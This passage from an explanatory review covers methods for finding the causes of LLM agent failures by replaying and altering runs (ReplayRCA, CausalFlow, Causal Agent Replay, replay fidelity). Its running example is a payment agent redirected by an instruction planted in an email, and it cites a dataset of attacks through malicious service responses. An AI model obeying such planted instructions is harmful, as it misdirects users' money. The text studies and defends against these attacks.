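Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, apply this idea to machines. In passive diagnosis, a monitor only observes. In *active diagnosis*, the designer also chooses what the system does, so that its faults become distinguishable. Their example has a pump, a valve and one sensor, which detects flow. The controller must start the pump and open the valve when there is demand, then stop the pump and close the valve, but the order is free. Suppose the valve sticks while it is open:

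| Order of commands | Readings, healthy valve | Readings, valve stuck open |
|---|---|---|
| open valve, start pump, stop pump, close valve | none, flow, none, none | none, flow, none, none |
| start pump, open valve, close valve, stop pump | none, flow, none, none | none, flow, flow, none |

With the first order, the pump is already off when the valve fails to close, so the fault can stay hidden through any number of cycles. With the second, water keeps flowing after the command to close. Sampath and colleagues start with a controller that may use either order and remove only the behaviour that would leave a fault undiagnosed. The final controller can still use the first order if it starts the pump before opening the valve in the next cycle, because any flow before the command to open the valve reveals the fault.

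A developer could do something similar with the payment agent by making the planner choose an account twice, once before it reads any email and once after. If the log shows account 19 and then account 72, the email probably caused the change. The evidence is weaker when the request names no account, because the planner may then switch by chance. The developer has to build this in before the failure, but an investigator can still intervene on a copy of the run afterward.

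### What it means to be the cause

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined causes in terms of such interventions. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, describes two versions. A fact is a *counterfactual cause* of an outcome if changing that fact alone changes the outcome. An *actual cause* may need other changes as well, called a contingency set, which must not change the outcome on their own. If the smallest contingency set has n members, the fact's responsibility is 1/(1 + n).

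Bertossi proves that these definitions match Reiter's theory of diagnosis. A component is a counterfactual cause of a contradiction exactly when it is a diagnosis by itself, and an actual cause exactly when it belongs to some minimal diagnosis. In the earlier example with a wrong amount and a wrong account, the diagnoses were {S} (the planner) and {R, H} (the reader and the handoff). The planner therefore has a responsibility of 1, and the reader and the handoff have ½ each.

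However, "changing" a component in this calculation only means dropping the assumption that it works. The planner has a responsibility of 1 even if it worked perfectly and the reader and handoff were both faulty. To find out which explanation is true, an investigator has to correct a component and rerun the agent. Because a language model may act differently on each run, the investigator has to compare how often the agent fails with and without the correction.

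### Restoring a run and changing one action

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this comparison to score how well language models diagnose failures. Their agents work in a simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, send emails and correct stock. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The test then works as follows:

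1. A program re-executes the recorded actions before that step and checks that every result matches the original exactly.
2. It carries out the replacement instead of the agent's original action.
3. The same agent continues by itself to the end. This happens five times, and a program checks each final result.
4. The program repeats the test with the agent's original action at the same step.

The score, called *causal repair*, is the difference between the two success rates:

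$$\hat{\rho}(t,a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a_t)$$

Here t is the step, a′ is the replacement, aₜ is the original action, and Y is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The second term is a placebo, which keeps a diagnosis from getting credit when the agent does better on a second try by chance. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps and kept the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

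In one 44-step run, the agent owed a customer compensation but didn't send a correct email about it. One model replaced the email at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded. Only one of five succeeded in the placebo, which kept the original email, so the replacement scored 80 points, the difference between the two success rates. Another model changed a refund at step 42 and scored −60, because none of its continuations succeeded but three of the five placebos did. Two models instead made the agent look up an order at step 34, which succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none of five for the placebo. If the lookup had no effect, all three successes would still fall on its side one time in twelve, so this result could be due to chance.

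### Explaining a failure and preventing one

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures that the agents tended to repeat. Scores ranged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7, but no two models differed by a statistically significant amount. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, where Haiku scored 47.4. There were five failures that no model could repair.

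Always naming the last step scored very well against the labels that Naagarajan and Streif examined, but it does much worse when the score depends on a repair. Under repair-based scoring, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose the step and 28.1 when it had to use the last one.

In a second test, models supervised runs as they happened. The supervisor could approve or replace each irreversible action before it was taken. It could intervene only once per run, and it was not told whether the run would fail. The table shows the average causal repair on the same 62 failures for the four models that took both tests.

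| Model | After the run | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 |

Only the drop for GPT-6.1 Sol was statistically significant. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs, but it often did so early by making the agent read something, and the agent could still make the same mistake later. A small open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 43.5 points during the run. The supervisors also intervened in 1 to 8 of 25 runs that would have succeeded, which did almost no harm in this environment.

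A high causal repair score doesn't identify the root cause, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. If an agent skips a policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step can fix the outcome. In the Halden case, replacing the final payment with a payment to 19 would work whether the failure came from an unclear request, a planted instruction or a composition error, so the repair would score high in all three cases. To isolate the cause, the investigator has to change the suspected cause itself.

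### Redrawing a step or correcting it

Two other methods use reruns to give each step a share of the blame. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps the earlier steps fixed and has the same model make a decision again. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write as many as three corrected versions of a step.

| | Causal Agent Replay | CausalFlow |
|---|---|---|
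| What changes | one decision, drawn again from the same model | one step, replaced with a correction |
| Score | change in the probability of failure | 1 if any correction leads to success, otherwise 0 |
| Test cases | small artificial models with known causes | 1,299 failures on four benchmarks |

Redrawing one decision also redraws all the later ones, which makes early steps look important. Suppose the request names no account and the planner picks 72 half the time. If we restart the run at the mail search, half of the new runs pay 19, although the search had nothing to do with the error. Restarting at any later step up to the planner's choice gives the same result. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a redraw still makes a clear difference. In this example, that step is the planner's choice, because the account is already fixed by the time of the payment.

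This rule identifies a decision but doesn't explain why the agent made it. If a planted line makes the planner choose 72 in 90% of runs, a redraw changes the result only 10% of the time and can easily miss the effect. A redraw doesn't help with the composition error, because the payment component misreads the correct choice every time. Shah also includes operations that replace a tool's result or edit what the model has read, which can test whether the email affected the choice.

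Shah uses Shapley values to divide responsibility between two decisions that cause a failure only together. In an artificial model with three steps, the method gave the two responsible steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third about zero, which is close to the correct answer. The tests don't show how well the method would work on real failures, and it doesn't cover tools with real side effects.

CausalFlow's test is more realistic. It covers arithmetic, programming, web research and medical research, and the method repaired 42.7% of the failures. But CausalFlow could not rerun the later steps on the web and medical research benchmarks, so a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. People who checked 30 repairs from each of these benchmarks judged 90.9% of the web repairs and 86.2% of the medical ones correct.

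### When a replacement rescues the run by luck

CausalFlow identifies a step as a cause of the failure if a single replacement for it leads to success. When the later steps are random, this can happen by chance even if the original step was harmless. Suppose a failed run has a 27.7% chance of succeeding on any retry, the average for random restarts in ReplayRCA. If three replacements were tried at a step and none had any effect, at least one of the three reruns would still succeed 62% of the time. In a run with ten harmless steps, the method would wrongly identify about six as causes.

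Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, show how much results can change without any repair. They reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 new runs failed. They also describe a failed run in which the agent had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years but never obtained the weather records. In a complete rerun, the agent still lacked the records but gave the accepted answer, 30%, from general knowledge. The benchmark counted the rerun as a success even though the original problem remained.

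A replacement can also contain the answer to the task. Bonagiri and colleagues gave the right answer to the model that writes corrections, with an instruction not to use it directly. Withholding the answer from this model lowered the result by 21 percentage points on the web research benchmark and by 6 on the medical one. Some of the successful corrections may therefore have supplied missing information rather than fixed a faulty step.

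Applying a placebo at the same step controls for the effect of giving the agent a second chance. Changing an unrelated step is another useful control. Luan and colleagues found that intervening once at a suspicious step repaired 20.15% of 536 failures, while intervening once at a random step repaired 3.73%. The intervention at the suspicious step also included specific advice, so choosing a better step may not explain the whole difference. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a replay to revise the diagnosis, rather than treating every successful repair as proof that the first diagnosis was right.

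### The argument for an executed counterfactual

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a person or model reading a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. Anyone who claims that part of an agent's history caused its failure should restore the agent to that point, change only that part, and let the agent continue.

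They describe four kinds of change:

- repairing earlier errors in the history
- keeping the same words but attributing them to a different source
- substituting a neutral history of the same length
- inserting an error, an outdated value or a summary

The second is especially relevant to planted instructions. An investigator could test how much the apparent source matters by presenting the same sentence about account 72 as the user's message instead of an email.

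In a dataset of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the unsafe runs involved a malicious response from an online service. This doesn't show that such responses are unusually dangerous, because 84.6% of the labelled tasks used that kind of attack. After adjustment for the kind of attack and behaviour, the data were compatible with service responses being either more or less dangerous than files stored on the agent's computer.

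The researchers also tested replay itself. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then compared restored runs with the originals. The saved data matched exactly, and copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another. But the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time, because the saved state didn't include the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, every restored run matched the original.

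Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a two-part reporting standard. Researchers must support a claim about a cause either by intervening on that particular run or by using a method validated with interventions on representative cases. They must also publish a *replay certificate*, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and an unedited reference run. If the claim depends on exact replay, the runs must match step by step. If it concerns how often an outcome occurs, the results of repeated restored runs must be within a preset margin of those of repeated original runs.

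The evidence supports caution about both reading an agent's record and replaying its run, but doesn't show how often either one identifies the wrong cause. The replay test used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the differences in tool failures never changed the final result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that they didn't apply their proposed standard in either measurement. They say that earlier methods, including Causal Agent Replay, CausalFlow and REFLECT, don't report the necessary certificate.

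### When reading the record is enough

The argument for rerunning an agent is strongest for claims about what influenced a language model's decision, because nobody can calculate that decision from a written rule. It is much weaker for ordinary code. If the log shows which account "1" referred to in each component, an engineer can find the mismatch without a rerun, and rerunning is then useful mainly for testing the repair.

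Sometimes a program can calculate the effect of a change without running the agent. To produce their customer-service labels, Naagarajan and Streif replay only the database changes and look for the first one after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right final state. This requires no language model, and it identifies the harmful change but not the reason for it.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system for improving how agents manage the text they read. The system examines the record first and uses replay only if the record doesn't settle the cause. This seems sensible, especially since the option to rerun steps raised accuracy by only three percentage points in Chen and colleagues' tests. The proposed standard also allows diagnosis from the record if someone has validated the method with interventions.

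A company doesn't always need to know which of two defects caused a failure, since it should fix both anyway. A rerun is more useful when the answer would change what the company does next, such as whether it retrains the planner or restricts its access to email.

### What a replay needs

A replay needs a log with more information than a monitor would normally read. Luan and colleagues store the task, the starting state, the configuration, every request to a model or tool with its response, and the order and dependencies of the steps. The code must also stay the same. During replay, their system supplies the stored responses up to a chosen step. It checks each new request against the original and stops if they differ. From the chosen step onward, the model and tools give new responses.

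Replays that reused some steps from the original run reproduced the original failure in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for complete reruns. The advantage was about 26 percentage points when the replay reused at least nine steps, but most replays reused only two or three.

Matching every visible result may still not be enough. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) replayed 71 failures from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the original runs in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. Most of the additional matches had previously differed only in printed details about when login tokens expired. When only database changes and test results had to match, 66 replays passed without the resets and 70 passed with them.

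One run passed every check under both settings, but Liu and Lu found a difference when they added another short program, which logged out and then tried to edit a playlist with an earlier login token. The edit worked under one setting but failed under the other, where the earlier and current tokens were identical and logging out had cancelled both. A replay that reproduces the original failure may therefore still be unsuitable for testing what the agent would do next.

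Some obstacles can't be solved by logging more data:

- **Irreversible actions.** A stored response that says "payment sent" doesn't put the money back or create the payment in a test bank. The investigator has to restore the outside system too, or use a simulated copy.
- **Changing websites.** In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered in the original run because it was receiving too many requests.
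- **Changed or retired models.** When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a model hosted by another company, none of the four pairs of answers they compared matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 matched. If a provider retires a model, a rerun on its replacement tests a different agent.
- **Too little time.** ReplayRCA runs contain an average of 17 points at which an action can't be undone. Testing one replacement at each, with five continuations and five placebos, would require 170 continuations.

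During a live run, a monitor can compare just the agent's next decision with and without a piece of text, as AttriGuard does. This avoids repeating actions in the outside world and takes much less time than a full rerun, but it doesn't show whether a different decision would lead to success.

### Changing one thing at a time in the payment example

Suppose the company can restore its agent with a copy of the mailbox and a simulated bank. The investigator starts each rerun from the beginning and makes one change: naming account 19 in the request, removing the planted text, or making both components use the full account number. The table gives invented failure rates for a planner that follows planted instructions more readily than the one in the earlier example.

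| Change | U: unclear request | I: injected instruction | C: composition error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Clarify the request | 5% | 90% | 100% |
| Remove the planted text | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| Correct the handoff | 50% | 90% | 5% |

The first row is the placebo. Without it, an investigator who removed an ordinary email after an unclear request might see half the reruns succeed and conclude that the email caused the failure. The remaining 5% are the planner's own mistakes. For the composition error, the investigator could also keep the planner's recorded choice and rerun only the payment code. One rerun would then be enough, because that code always gives the same result for the same input.

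Now suppose the request is unclear and the email also contains a planted line. The planner fails in 95% of reruns. Clarifying the request lowers this to 90%, removing the planted line lowers it to 50%, and doing both lowers it to 5%. For this planner, the planted line is the larger problem. The investigator should always test the changes together as well as separately, in case either defect alone is enough to cause the failure.

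Detecting a small effect takes many more reruns than detecting a large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 95% to 90% at the usual 5% significance level, the investigator would need more than 400 runs of each version. Even then, the rates wouldn't show whether the line made the difference in the original run. The investigator could try to find out by using the same random numbers with and without the line, but Shah notes that random choices are hard to match once the model is reading different text.

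Repeating the same invoice also can't show whether the fault affects other work. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) test this by creating new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the setting. They use at least three new tasks and treat an error as a general behaviour of the agent if it recurs in at least two thirds of them. For the composition error, the company could try invoices from other suppliers with two accounts. If those payments also go to the wrong account, the problem isn't limited to Halden.
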